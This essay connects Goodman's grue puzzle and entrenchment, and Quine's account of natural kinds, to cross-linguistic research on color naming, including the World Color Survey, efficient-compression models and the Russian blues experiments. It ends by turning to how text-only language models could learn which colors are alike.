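# Color categories, cross-linguistic variation and the natural kinds of language models

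## Projectible predicates, entrenchment and natural kinds

English has separate common words for green and blue, while many languages have a single word for both. Languages also differ in how they group relatives, spatial arrangements and containers. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn from text written by speakers of many languages, so it is an open question whose categories a model picks up. A further question is what the model can do with those categories. Naming a color is a different ability from generalizing with a color category, as when someone concludes from the green emeralds seen so far that the next emerald will be green.

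Most of the vocabulary for discussing generalization comes from two American philosophers, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine. Goodman held that the categories people rightly generalize with are the ones their community has generalized with before. Quine thought that people first sort things by an inborn sense of similarity, which science later corrects.

A *predicate* is a word or phrase, such as "green", that applies to some things and not others. *Projecting* a predicate means extending it from examined cases to unexamined ones. Only some predicates are *projectible*, meaning that it is legitimate to project them. In Goodman's example, finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives some reason to expect that the next piece will, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives no reason to expect the same of the man beside him. "All copper conducts electricity" and "All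 men in this room are third sons" have the same form, so something other than form must explain the difference.

### Green and grue

Goodman published a first version of his puzzle in 1946 and the familiar one in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Take a date that still lies ahead, say the start of 2040. His invented predicate "grue" applies to a thing examined before that date if the thing is green, and to any other thing if it is blue. (An ordinary green-or-blue word mentions no date and is a different matter.)

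Every emerald examined so far is green. Because they were all examined before 2040, they are also all grue. The generalizations "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" therefore have the same positive instances, and neither has a counterexample. They differ only about emeralds not examined before 2040, which are green if the first generalization is true and blue if the second is. We expect those emeralds to be green, but on the simple account of induction, where a generalization gains support from its instances, the two generalizations are equally well supported.

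Under Goodman's definition, whether a stone is grue depends partly on when someone examines it, so a grue stone can stay the same color forever. *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst, 2014) uses a simpler variant, in which a thing is grue before a chosen date if it is green, and after that date if it is blue. A stone that stayed grue in Dorst's sense would turn from green to blue on that date. Both definitions raise the same puzzle.

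The problem is more general than one odd word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* compares it to drawing a curve through data points. However many points there are, many curves pass through all of them but give different values for the next one. If every predicate were projectible, a person could confirm almost anything by choosing suitable predicates.

The natural response is that "grue" has a date built into it and "green" does not. Goodman's answer was to add a partner predicate, "bleen", which applies to things examined before 2040 if they are blue and to other things if they are green. The four words then cover the cases like this:

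| Color of the thing | Examined before 2040 | Not examined before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | green, grue | green, bleen |
| Blue | blue, bleen | blue, grue |

An English speaker defines "grue" as "examined before 2040 and green, or not examined before 2040 and blue". Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would define "green" as "examined before 2040 and grue, or not examined before 2040 and bleen". So which predicates count as time-dependent varies with the language one starts from. Even a predicate that does refer to a time can be legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang", which is useful in cosmology.

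Dorst notices a gap in this answer. We are not grue speakers, so if the aim is only to separate good predicates from bad ones, it is unclear why it should matter that some imaginary people would draw the line elsewhere. Dorst finds the missing step in a later exchange. In 1960 the philosophers Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein proposed that a sound color predicate is one that a single picture can represent. Green paint alone can represent green, while grue needs green paint for the early cases and blue for the late ones. Goodman replied that black and white cross-hatching could represent grue in a single picture. That is an odd way to represent a color, but ruling it out for that reason relies on how people are used to representing things. If custom may be invoked there, one might as well appeal directly to the custom of using "green" and not "grue".

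On Dorst's reading, this is Goodman's general strategy. Whatever test a critic proposes, Goodman looks for an unusual interpretation on which "grue" passes it, then observes that only habit excludes that interpretation. A 1975 proposal by the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson is harder to answer this way. Suppose the emeralds in our sample had not been examined before the date. Jackson says they would still have been green, because looking at an emerald does not affect its color. They would therefore not have been grue, so only the green generalization survives the change of circumstances. That seems right, but a grue speaker could hold that unexamined emeralds would have stayed grue, which is to say blue, and our confidence that they would have stayed green rests on the very inductions in dispute. Jackson describes well how we reason with "green", but it is much less clear that he has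 a reason a grue speaker would have to accept.

### Goodman's rule

In chapter IV of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman stops looking for a defect in "grue" and turns to the historical record, where people have often projected "green" but hardly anyone has projected "grue". He calls this a difference in *entrenchment*. A predicate is well entrenched when people have projected it, or any other predicate with the same extension (the class of things a predicate applies to), many times.

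Before appealing to entrenchment, Goodman restricts attention to generalizations of the form "All As are Bs" that are supported (some examined As are Bs), unviolated (no examined A has failed to be a B) and unexhausted (the evidence does not already settle every case). Both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" meet these conditions. By his definition, two such hypotheses *conflict* when neither follows from the other and they ascribe to the same thing two different predicates, only one of which applies to it.

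Under this definition, two hypotheses can conflict without contradicting each other logically. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" would both be true if every emerald were green and had been examined before 2040. They conflict because some emerald will not be examined before then, and if it is green, it is not grue. "All emeralds are green" does not conflict with "All emeralds are hard", since an emerald can be both, or with "All emeralds are colored", which it implies.

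When two hypotheses conflict, the one with the much better entrenched predicate overrides the other. According to Dorst, the winner must have a significantly better entrenched predicate in one position in the sentence and one at least as well entrenched in the other. Both emerald hypotheses have "emerald" as their first predicate, but "green" has a long record of projection and "grue" has almost none, so the green hypothesis wins. In later editions of the book, a hypothesis can override another only if it does not itself conflict with a still better entrenched one.

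Critics sometimes miss that entrenchment only serves to decide between conflicting hypotheses. The rule allows a new scientific term with no history, as long as the hypothesis containing it doesn't conflict with a better entrenched one. When two conflicting hypotheses have predicates with about equally long records, the rule doesn't favor either, which matters a good deal when the records belong to two languages.

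Goodman adds that, strictly, "not the word itself but the class it selects is what becomes entrenched". So a word coined this morning with exactly the extension of "green" is already as entrenched as "green". Word frequency is therefore at best an indirect measure of entrenchment, because other words may share the same extension. Many uses of a word are also not projections. Someone who says that the car parked outside is green, for example, predicts nothing about other cars. Goodman conceded that his distinction between projective and other uses was inexact, and in the 1960 reply he seems to rely on mere tradition of use instead. Dorst accordingly advises against resting much on the distinction.

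Dorst's main objection to making classes the bearers of entrenchment is that Goodman needs to know which class people have been projecting, and the record of past projections does not determine this. He draws on Saul Kripke's puzzle, which comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Define "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When asked for 68 plus 57, she answers 125. Her earlier sums do not establish that this answer fits what she meant by "plus", because they are equally consistent with "quus". She might say that she meant the result of putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them, but a skeptic can then ask what she meant by "count", which she had also applied to only finitely many heaps.

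Uses of "green" are in the same position, since all of them so far took place before 2040 and fit the class of green things and the class of grue things equally. If we can't tell from the record which class people were picking out, we can't tell which class is entrenched. Dorst concludes that facts about entrenchment are no easier to learn than facts about which classes are natural, and Goodman's theory was attractive because it avoided the latter. The argument is most damaging to Goodman's own view, because he thought we could find out which predicates are entrenched simply by checking the record of past use. Someone who assumes that "green" has always meant green can keep the rule, but Goodman did not argue for that assumption.

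### Is entrenchment an accident?

Most philosophers have had a blunter complaint, which is that Goodman describes what people do when he should have said why it is right. Dorst separates the task of distinguishing acceptable inductions from unacceptable ones from the task of justifying the acceptable ones. Goodman took on the first and thought it was a mistake to treat the second as a separate task. In his view, people justify a rule of inference by showing that it agrees with the particular inferences they accept, and they justify particular inferences by showing that they agree with the rules. They adjust each until the two match, and there is no further standard to appeal to.

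If "green" has a long record of use only because speakers happened to take up that word, then its entrenchment is a linguistic accident, and it seems absurd that such an accident should bear on the color of stones still in the ground. A reader will at least want to know why "green" became entrenched and "grue" did not.

One reply keeps Goodman's rule and supplies the explanation. Consider predicates that are just like "grue" except that their dates lie in the past. Someone in 1899 who projected the version with the date 1900 would have expected emeralds first examined from then on to be blue, but they were green. The same goes for versions with the date 1950 or 1990. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy set its date at 2010 and Dorst set his at 2020, and emeralds are still green after both. Each time such a date passes and emeralds stay green, the prediction made with "green" is right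 and the one made with the grue-like predicate is wrong. People who projected such predicates would have been disappointed repeatedly, so it is no accident that nobody kept doing it.

As an explanation of how "green" got its record, this seems to me... 

sound as far as it goes. It does less as a justification. The version of "grue" with the date 2040 has not failed yet. To hold the failures of its older relatives against it, one has to treat past-dated and future-dated predicates as the same sort of thing, and a determined skeptic can sort them differently, with a break at 2040. The reply also removes only predicates whose projections went wrong. A category that takes in both green and blue things has no such failures behind it, since every green emerald belongs to it too. So the reply explains why no community projects "grue" and gives no help in choosing between the color vocabularies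 that communities really have.

### Quine's innate similarity

The skeptic who sorts predicates with a break at 2040 has a strange idea of which things resemble each other, and Quine (1969) begins *Natural Kinds* with resemblance. He considers Goodman's puzzle together with one from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Each black raven tends to confirm that all ravens are black, which is logically equivalent to "All non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is a non-black non-raven, so it should also tend to confirm that all ravens are black, which seems absurd. Quine answers that "raven" and "black" are projectible, while "non-raven" and "non-black" are not. He proposes that a projectible predicate is one that is true of all and only the things of some kind. Ravens form a kind, but non-ravens do not, and neither do grue things.

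Appealing to kinds only helps if we can say something about what kinds are, and Quine admits that the notion is hard to define. A kind could be defined by similarity, as a set whose members are all more like one another than any of them is like an outsider, but Goodman had already found the flaw in a definition of this sort by Rudolf Carnap. In the set of things that are red and round, red and wooden, or round and wooden, any two members share a feature, but there is no feature that all of them share, and nobody would call the set a kind.

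Quine concludes that similarity is too basic to define, yet we cannot do without it. A child who learns "green" from a few samples has to apply the word to new things, and the samples resemble other things in endless ways. The child could not begin unless some resemblances already counted for more than others, so some standard of similarity must be in place before any words are. Quine speaks of an innate flair for natural kinds. In a passage that Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he counts the sense of similarity among our animal endowments and suggests that, so far as it fits the regularities of nature, natural selection presumably produced it. Animals with a poor sense of which things go together would have made poor guesses about food and danger.

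Evolutionary explanations have the same limit as the record of past failures. An animal that sorted by grue with the date 2040 would have done as well up to now as one that sorted by green, so selection cannot have favored either one. Evolution does give us a reason to think that people everywhere start out seeing much the same similarities.

Quine says that a person's system of kinds changes and "even turns multiple" with age, and that standards drawn from scientific theory eventually take over. His example is the marsupial mouse, which looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo but which zoologists group with the kangaroo. Color matters less by these scientific standards. *Simple Colours* (2009) quotes Quine's line that "Colour is king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles", and comments that most philosophers would accept at least the second half.

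That is awkward for "green," Goodman's favorite predicate. A *natural kind*, in the sense that matters for generalizing, is a group whose members share more than the feature used to pick them out. Emeralds qualify because they share a chemical composition, and with it a hardness and a density. Green things as such have little in common beyond looking green. The blog post *Natural and Projectible Predicates* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2008) argues, however, that green things share a real similarity in how their surfaces reflect light. A reader named Rachael replies that two objects can look the same color while reflecting none of the same wavelengths, provided they affect the three types of color receptor in the human eye in the same proportions. She would call "green" fairly projectible but also parochial, since a bee has no reason to care about it.

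Rachael seems to have the stronger argument. "Green" can be projectible of emeralds even though green things are not a natural kind, because "emerald" picks out the kind and "green" only has to be a feature that its members reliably share. Whether a category is projectible is therefore a separate question from whether it marks a natural kind, and the two are easiest to confuse in the case of color.

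### Whose past practice

Goodman avoided the word "natural" and preferred to speak of "relevant" kinds. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, sides with him and quotes his reasons. "Natural" does not suit kinds of musical work or machinery, and it suggests an absolute priority where the kinds in question are "rather habitual or traditional or devised for a new purpose". Habits and traditions belong to particular people. Entrenchment likewise depends on how often people have projected a predicate, and Dorst's summary of the theory specifies that these are the people of "our linguistic community".

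The phrase "better entrenched" causes no difficulty in Goodman's example, since no community projects "grue". But when two communities have long and successful records with different categories, the phrase has no definite meaning until one says for whom. This would not have troubled Goodman, who accepts in *Notes on the Well-Made World* (Goodman 1984) that there can be several right accounts of one world, such as one on which the earth stands still and another on which it moves. He also holds that a categorization is right because it is entrenched, not entrenched because it is right. On that view, both communities can be right, and no independent fact about kinds will settle which of them to follow.

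Quine's account leaves less room for differences between communities. If people sort things mostly by an inherited sense of similarity, different communities should have similar categories, at least in a domain as close to the senses as color, and the question of whose practice counts would rarely arise. If the sorting depends more on each community's practice, color words should differ in ways that human vision does not explain.

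## How languages divide the range of colors

Color is a good way to test these two accounts because researchers can show the same samples to speakers of any language and ask them to name each one. In the usual study, every speaker sees 330 *color chips*, one at a time and in a fixed random order. The chips cover 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each as saturated as possible, plus ten neutral shades from white to black. Speakers name each chip and also point to the best example of each word. Researchers combine the answers into a *naming map*, which shows the word that speakers of the language most often use for each chip.

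Most studies collect only *basic color terms*. According to *Comparing Distributions of Color Words*, a basic term is a single word that comes readily to speakers' minds. It does not name a kind of another color, as "scarlet" names a kind of red, or apply to only a few sorts of things, as "blonde" does. English is usually counted as having eleven: black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, orange, purple, pink and gray.

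The anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay started the modern debate with their book *Basic Color Terms* (1969), which compared 20 languages. They reported that languages have between two and eleven basic terms, and that languages with about the same number of terms tend to divide the colors in about the same way. They also proposed that languages acquire words for dark and light first, then red, then green and yellow, then blue, and then the rest.

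There were good reasons to doubt this evidence. According to Kay and Regier (2003), the main objections were that Berlin and Kay had judged by eye whether the categories of different languages clustered together, and that 17 of their 20 languages were written languages of industrialized societies. People easily see clusters in random dots, and industrial societies may have come to resemble one another. Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception using Multilingual Online Recruitment*, add that Berlin and Kay found their speakers in the San Francisco Bay Area and that most were bilingual. If English had influenced how those speakers used their first language, the 20 languages would have looked more alike than they were.

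Berlin, Kay and W. Merrifield answered with the World Color Survey, carried out between 1976 and 1980 according to *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*. The survey covers 110 unwritten languages of small, non-industrial societies, with about 24 speakers for each. The fieldworkers chose people who spoke only one language where possible. Most later arguments about color words rely on this data. Kay and Regier tested it statistically and found that the centers of color categories cluster across languages more than would be expected by chance.

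### From three words to eleven or more

Some of the survey's languages have very few color terms. *Universal Foci and Varying Boundaries in Linguistic Color Categories* (Regier, Kay and Cook, 2005) identifies four in west Africa (Bete, Ejagam, Wobé and Yacouba) whose terms center only on black, white and red. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has five terms. One centers near yellow but extends into what an English speaker would call green, and another covers much of green, blue and bluish purple.

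On an early visit, Kay encountered the Tahitian word *ninamu*, which covers both green and blue. In Nautilus' *Why Red Means Red in Almost Every Language*, he recalls being surprised that the Tahitian words for white, black, red and yellow matched the categories he already had.

Russian, unlike English, has no ordinary word that covers all blues. Speakers call lighter blues *goluboy* and darker ones *siniy*. Greek and Italian also have separate words for light and dark blue.

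The number of color words in a language depends a good deal on how one counts. Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Colour in Translation*, let people name 600 color samples however they liked, then worked out the smallest set of names that covers the whole range of colors. They needed 47 names for American English, 32 for British English, 32 for Greek, 27 for French and 7 for the language of the Himba, a people of Namibia, whose word *serandu* covers both red and pink. Since the American and British counts differ by 15, they must reflect more than the language itself. The gap between 7 and 27 is harder to attribute to method, though the researchers collected the Himba answers in the field and the others online.

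### Shared centers or conventional boundaries

Berlin and Kay thought that color words form around a few *focal colors*, which people everywhere see as the best examples of red, green and so on. In 1972 the psychologist Eleanor Heider supported this view with evidence that focal colors have an advantage even in tasks that do not require words, among speakers with very different color vocabularies.

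In 2000 Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff reversed this explanation. They tried to repeat Heider's result with speakers of Berinmo and could not. They also found that the speakers' best examples of some of their words were rather scattered. Roberson and her colleagues concluded that children learn from their community where one word stops and the next begins, and that the best example of a word is just the middle of the region inside those boundaries. The only general constraint they accepted was that if two colors share a word, the colors between them share it too.

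Regier and colleagues tested the two explanations against the World Color Survey. If focal colors are universal, the best examples should fall in the same few places whatever the language. They pooled the best examples that speakers of all 110 languages had chosen and counted the choices for each chip:

| Peak | Number of choices |
|---|---|
| White | 2,048 |
| Black | 1,988 |
| Yellow | 752 |
| Red | 668 |
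| Green | 351 |
| Blue | 253 |

These peaks lie at or near the best examples of the English words. The figures for white and black are weaker evidence than the other four, because those two chips are the lightest and darkest in the set, and a word for light or dark things would naturally have its best example there. Of the other four peaks, blue is the weakest.

A second test bears more directly on the dispute. If a best example is only the middle of a category, best examples should vary across languages as much as the middles do. Regier and his colleagues measured both in *CIELAB*, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colors approximates how different they look. For each of the 110 languages, they added up the distances from its words to the closest words in Berlin and Kay's 20 languages. The total averaged 5,597 for best examples and 6,392 for category middles. Best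 examples are therefore more alike across languages than category middles are, which is hard to explain if people derive best examples from category boundaries.

They also tried to predict the Berinmo boundaries by putting a bell-shaped distribution around each Berinmo best example in CIELAB and giving every chip the word whose distribution was strongest there. This gave 90% of the chips the right word, or 84% when they used the survey's general peaks instead of the Berinmo ones. But they had fitted the model's five adjustable widths to the same Berinmo data, and they concede that a reasonable fit may be unsurprising. Better evidence is that some other languages, including Yaminahua in Peru, have naming maps much like the Berinmo one. If each community were free to put its boundaries anywhere, we would not expect two communities on opposite sides of the Pacific to put them in such similar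 places.

This evidence favors shared centers, but Roberson's main observation that boundaries differ across languages still holds. Boundaries also matter more than centers for generalizing, because they determine whether a new object belongs to the category.

### Do color words affect how people see colors?

The relativists' other evidence comes from memory tests. In the standard test, a person briefly sees one color and then has to pick it out from a pair. According to *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, people generally do better when their language has different names for the two colors in the pair. English speakers do better on pairs that straddle the boundary between green and blue than on two greens or two blues. Berinmo speakers do better on pairs that straddle Berinmo boundaries, but not on pairs that straddle only English ones.

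Roberson's group also studied the Himba, whose language has five basic color terms by their count. *Language and Color Perception* reports their conclusion that Himba speakers organize colors differently from Berinmo speakers, even though the two languages have broadly similar categories. It also describes experiments with Korean speakers, whose language makes some color distinctions that English does not. They showed an advantage at those boundaries that English speakers didn't, although the two groups were equally good at detecting small differences between colors.

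The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that such memory experiments prove little, because a person may remember a color both as an image and as a word, and two fallible memories are better than one. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues avoided this problem in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (2007). They recruited 26 native speakers of Russian and 24 of English around Boston and showed them three blue squares at once, one above and two below. Participants pressed a key to indicate which of the lower squares was identical to the upper one. The squares stayed on the screen until the participant answered, so nobody had to remember a color.

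The 20 blues in the experiment ran from light to dark across the boundary between *goluboy* and *siniy*. If the Russian words affect the comparison, Russian speakers should be faster when the two lower squares have different Russian names. Participants did one block of trials with no other task, one while silently repeating an eight-digit number, and one while remembering a pattern of black squares in a grid. Repeating digits occupies the verbal system and remembering a pattern does not. After exclusions, 21 people remained in each group. These are their average response times, in milliseconds, for pairs of similar blues:

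| Second task | Russian speakers, across the boundary | Russian speakers, same side | English speakers, across the boundary | English speakers, same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Grid pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster across the boundary when they had no second task. Remembering the grid made little difference to this advantage, but repeating digits removed it. English speakers had no significant advantage in any condition, and neither group had one when the blues were further apart. Yet the English speakers put the boundary almost exactly where the Russian speakers did when Winawer and his colleagues asked them to sort the same squares into light and dark blue. So English speakers can draw the distinction, and Russian speakers, who have to draw it whenever they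 talk about something blue, seem to do so by habit.

The statistical support is modest. The effect's dependence on both the second task and the similarity of the colors was only just significant (p = 0.049). With no second task, Russian speakers were also less accurate on similar blues across the boundary, at 87% against 93%, so they may simply have been answering more hastily. Two further analyses by Winawer's group count against this. Three earlier experiments also found an advantage across the English boundary between green and blue, which a verbal task reduced, but they tested English speakers and so don't show a difference between languages.

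Because the digit task made the effect disappear, Winawer and his colleagues think that Russian does not permanently change how the visual system responds to blue. The words seem to affect the comparison while the person is making it. An experiment by Guillaume Thierry and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Cognition and Culture's *Language and colour, again*, suggests that language may have an effect earlier. Brain recordings showed that Greek speakers, who have separate words for light and dark blue, distinguished the two more strongly and quickly, apparently without attending to the difference.

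These experiments all test how people tell colors apart or remember them. They show that a community's color words can influence perception near a boundary, but they don't test whether people generalize using the categories those words mark. Someone who is quicker to see that two blues differ might still expect a light blue berry and a dark blue berry to taste the same.

### Good ways to divide one color space

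Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007), in *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space*, proposed a third view, that people share one perceptual color space and some ways of dividing it are better than others. They treated this, rather than shared focal colors or local convention, as the basic explanation. As *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* summarizes their measure, a division is good if it places similar colors together and dissimilar colors apart.

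This favors some boundaries over others because the chips form an irregular shape in CIELAB. Yellow, for example, sticks out. If the shape were perfectly regular, one could rotate the whole division without making it any worse. Languages with the same number of color words can end up with similar boundaries because their speakers have the same kind of eyes, and languages with more words will draw more boundaries.

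The rotation test uses this irregularity. Researchers take a language's naming map and shift all the names sideways by one or more of the 40 hue columns. This gives 39 imaginary languages with the same number of categories in the same arrangement, but in different places. If the real boundaries were only a matter of convention, the real language should do no better than its shifted versions. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) later repeated the test with a different measure of quality. The real system beat all 39 shifted versions in 93% of the languages, and most of them in the rest.

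That is strong evidence against purely conventional boundaries. It is weaker evidence that languages have the best possible ones, because the test only compares each real system with shifted copies of itself. The 2007 measure also works less well for larger vocabularies. Regier, Kay and Khetarpal considered divisions into at most six categories. Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, applied the same measure to seven to eleven. They got mixed results for seven to ten categories and unsatisfactory results for eleven, the number usually found in industrialized societies. They suggest that other criteria begin to matter as a vocabulary grows.

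### Efficient compression

Zaslavsky and her colleagues replaced the 2007 measure with one from information theory. A speaker names a color they have in mind, and a listener tries to work out the color from the word. More words let the listener guess better but make the vocabulary more complex. A vocabulary is an efficient *compression* of the colors if it couldn't be more accurate without being more complex.

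The speaker's idea of a color is slightly blurred. The model represents it as a cloud of probability around one chip in CIELAB, with a width that corresponds to the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colors apart. It then gives each vocabulary a score:

*F* = complexity − β × accuracy

*Complexity* is the amount of information, in bits, that the words carry about what the speaker has in mind. If everyone always uses the same word for the same color, a vocabulary of two equally common words has a complexity of one bit, and one of four equally common words has two bits. A vocabulary with a separate, equally common word for each of the 330 chips would have a little over eight bits. *Accuracy* is the amount of information that the word gives the listener about the actual color. β is the weight given to a bit of accuracy relative to a bit of complexity, and the best vocabulary for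 a given β is the one with the lowest *F*.

A word can never give the listener more information about the color than it carries about the speaker's blurred idea, so accuracy is never greater than complexity. When β is 1, this means *F* cannot go below zero, and using a single word for every color already makes it zero. Distinguishing between colors can lower *F* further only when β is greater than 1. As β rises, the best vocabulary gains categories one after another, until at very high values every chip has its own word.

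For each language, Zaslavsky and her colleagues found the β at which its vocabulary comes closest to the ideal one. The values averaged 1.03 and varied very little. At β = 1.03, an extra distinction is worth having only if it adds at least about 0.97 bits of accuracy for each bit of complexity. The languages also came close to the ideal, with an average shortfall of 0.18, compared with 0.70 on a version of the earlier efficiency measure. Small changes in β just above 1 account for much of the difference between languages with few color words and languages with many.

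The model also predicts blurred boundaries. In a naming map each chip has one word, but real speakers disagree about borderline colors. In the model, this disagreement is efficient. If some speakers call a bluish green "green" and others call it "blue", the vocabulary uses fewer bits on a distinction that matters little, and a listener who hears either word can still guess the color fairly well.

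New categories can therefore appear gradually. Agarabi and Dyimini, two of the survey's languages, each have six main categories and broadly similar systems. Dyimini has a clear category for blue, but Agarabi speakers agree much less on what to call blue chips. The model places the two languages close together, just after the point where blue starts to become a separate category. So a community may go through a long period in which its members disagree about whether blue has its own name.

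How clearly a language names a color also depends on the color's lightness and saturation. In *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people at a university in Almaty, Kazakhstan, to name 18 samples of red, yellow and green in their own words, in Kazakh, Russian or English. Participants gave a name in the expected category for 66% of the green samples, 46% of the red and 39% of the yellow. They gave a bright, light yellow a "yellow" name 94% of the time, but a yellow of medium lightness and saturation only 4% of the time, sometimes calling it "brown" or "mustard" instead.

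The ranking of the three colors is less certain than these figures make it seem, because it depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. For example, they counted "lime green" as green but put "lime" in a category of its own. The experiment also can't show whether the three languages differ, because Toganas and her colleagues merged all the answers into one vocabulary, and 694 of the 975 answers were in Russian.

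The compression model fails mainly on languages with few color words. It predicts that yellow gets its own category first, followed by black, white and red. But the languages in the survey with the smallest vocabularies have black, white and red and no dominant yellow category. Zaslavsky and her colleagues suggest that these languages may be slightly less than optimal. That is possible, but one could explain any wrong prediction this way.

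The general approach has had some success outside color. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, cite support from hundreds of languages in areas including household objects and personal pronouns. They also note that invented color vocabularies become more efficient as people learn them from one another. Much of this work comes from Zaslavsky's group.

A language with four color words and a language with eleven can both be close to the limit of efficiency, at slightly different values of β. Efficiency explains why real vocabularies belong to a fairly small family, but it does not single out one of them as correct, so it cannot settle whether to follow English or Berinmo.

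### What people need to talk about, and whom they talk to

The score also depends on how often people need to mention each color. A distinction between two reds is more useful to people who often talk about red things. Zaslavsky and her colleagues estimated these needs from the naming data and used the same estimate for all languages. To guard against circularity, they made the estimate from some of the languages and tested it on others. When they assumed instead that people mention all colors equally often, the average shortfall rose only from 0.18 to 0.24. But the predicted naming patterns fitted the real ones much less well, with the average mismatch rising from 0.18 to 0.39, where zero is a perfect match. So most languages look fairly efficient on either assumption, but the exact shapes of their categories seem to depend on what people need to talk about.

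Other evidence also suggests that color use matters. Ratnasingam, Piantadosi and colleagues, in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, found that in the survey's 110 languages, words communicate warm colors (reds and yellows) better than cool ones (greens and blues), despite large differences between the vocabularies. The biologist Joshua Plotkin and his co-workers reversed the usual calculation. They assumed that each of 130 vocabularies was efficient and inferred how often its speakers must need each color. The inferred needs differ between languages. This method is useful for generating hypotheses, but showing that needs shape the words requires a separate measure of what people talk about.

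A language's color categories can change as its speakers' needs and their contact with other communities change. Niedermann's group describes two cases from earlier research. Color categories in Japanese have changed considerably in less than fifty years, and researchers have proposed that the language is borrowing "pink" from English as a basic term. The Tsimane', who live in the Bolivian Amazon, have also changed the number of color terms they use. Ratnasingam, Piantadosi and their colleagues attribute this to industrialization, which brought in artificial objects of many colors and more contact with other cultures.

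These two cases are weaker evidence than they seem that bilingual people's categories shift toward those of their second language, because they involve changes in whole communities, where new objects and new words arrive together. The Russian speakers in Boston had all learned English between the ages of 7 and 21 but still showed the Russian advantage at the boundary between the two blues. Contact has not made everyone's categories the same either, since Niedermann and his colleagues still found different naming maps among internet users in a comparison of people with GPT-4 across 22 languages.

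Language contact also complicates Goodman's idea of entrenchment. Because entrenchment belongs to classes, not words, a borrowed word that covers exactly the same colors as an old one inherits the old word's record. A borrowed word that covers a new range of colors has hardly any record among its new speakers, though it may have a long one among the people they borrowed it from.

### Why a green-or-blue word is not grue

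A word like *ninamu*, like Goodman's "grue", applies to both green things and blue things, and some linguists call such words "grue". But unlike Goodman's "grue", *ninamu* applies to a green stone and a blue stone regardless of when anyone examines them.

A region is *convex* if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. The one constraint that Roberson and her colleagues place on color words is close to saying that color categories are convex. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors has proposed that natural properties in general correspond to convex regions in a space of similarities, and the linguist Gerhard Jäger found that the categories in the World Color Survey are roughly convex. A word for green or blue fits this pattern because it also covers the blue-greens between them.

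Color space has no dimension for dates, so "grue" does not name a region of it. If we add the date of examination as a dimension, the region that "grue" names is not convex. Suppose the chosen date is the start of 2040. A green stone examined in 2030 and a blue stone first examined in 2050 are then both grue. Halfway between them is a blue-green stone first examined in 2040, which is neither green nor blue and so isn't grue.

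A grue speaker could reply that we drew the space to suit ourselves, and that in a space with "grue" and "bleen" as its basic directions, "green" would be the oddly shaped category. CIELAB is based on which colors look alike to people, so the argument from convexity assumes Quine's shared sense of similarity. It explains why no community has a word like "grue", but it doesn't give a skeptic who rejects our standard of similarity a reason to accept that standard.

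A word that covers both green and blue doesn't conflict with "green" over emeralds, since every green emerald is also *ninamu*. Conflicts can arise when two categories overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose that every fruit of some species examined so far has been yellowish green. An English speaker may conclude that all of them are green, while a Berinmo speaker may apply the word that centers near yellow and extends into green. Both generalizations fit every fruit so far, but a deep green fruit would fit only the English one, and a plain yellow fruit only the Berinmo one. Both words have long records of use, and neither has a gap like the one in "grue", so neither Goodman's rule nor convexity determines which of the two to project.

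## How text alone conveys which colors are alike

Quine's inborn sense of similarity and the efficient vocabularies that Zaslavsky and her colleagues described both depend on how alike two colors look to people. A language model trained only on text has no visual input, so anything it learns about which colors are alike must come from how people write about them.

### Shared contexts

People often describe fruit, hair, embers and sunsets as red or orange, and much less often as blue. A language model can learn this pattern because it learns by predicting words from the words around them. It represents each word as a long list of numbers, called a *vector*. Words that fit into the same places in sentences end up with similar vectors, because the model has to predict them from the same surroundings. So if people use the names of similar colors for similar things, those names should have similar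 vectors.

Two words can share contexts without appearing in the same sentence. In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, the psychologists van Paridon and Lupyan give the example of one sentence about cooking with green tomatoes and another about cooking with unripe tomatoes. The sentences link "green" to "unripe" through the shared word "tomatoes".

To find out how much such indirect links matter, van Paridon and Lupyan used ratings from an earlier study in which 20 sighted and 12 congenitally blind speakers of New Zealand English placed nine color words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. They added ratings by 130 sighted American students, then trained fastText, a simple program that gives each word one vector, on a large collection of American fiction. To place "blue" on the scale from cold to hot, they subtracted the vector for "cold" from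 the vector for "hot" and measured how closely the vector for "blue" pointed in that direction. These positions predicted the ratings moderately well, with a standardized effect of 0.40 for sighted people and 0.33 for blind people.

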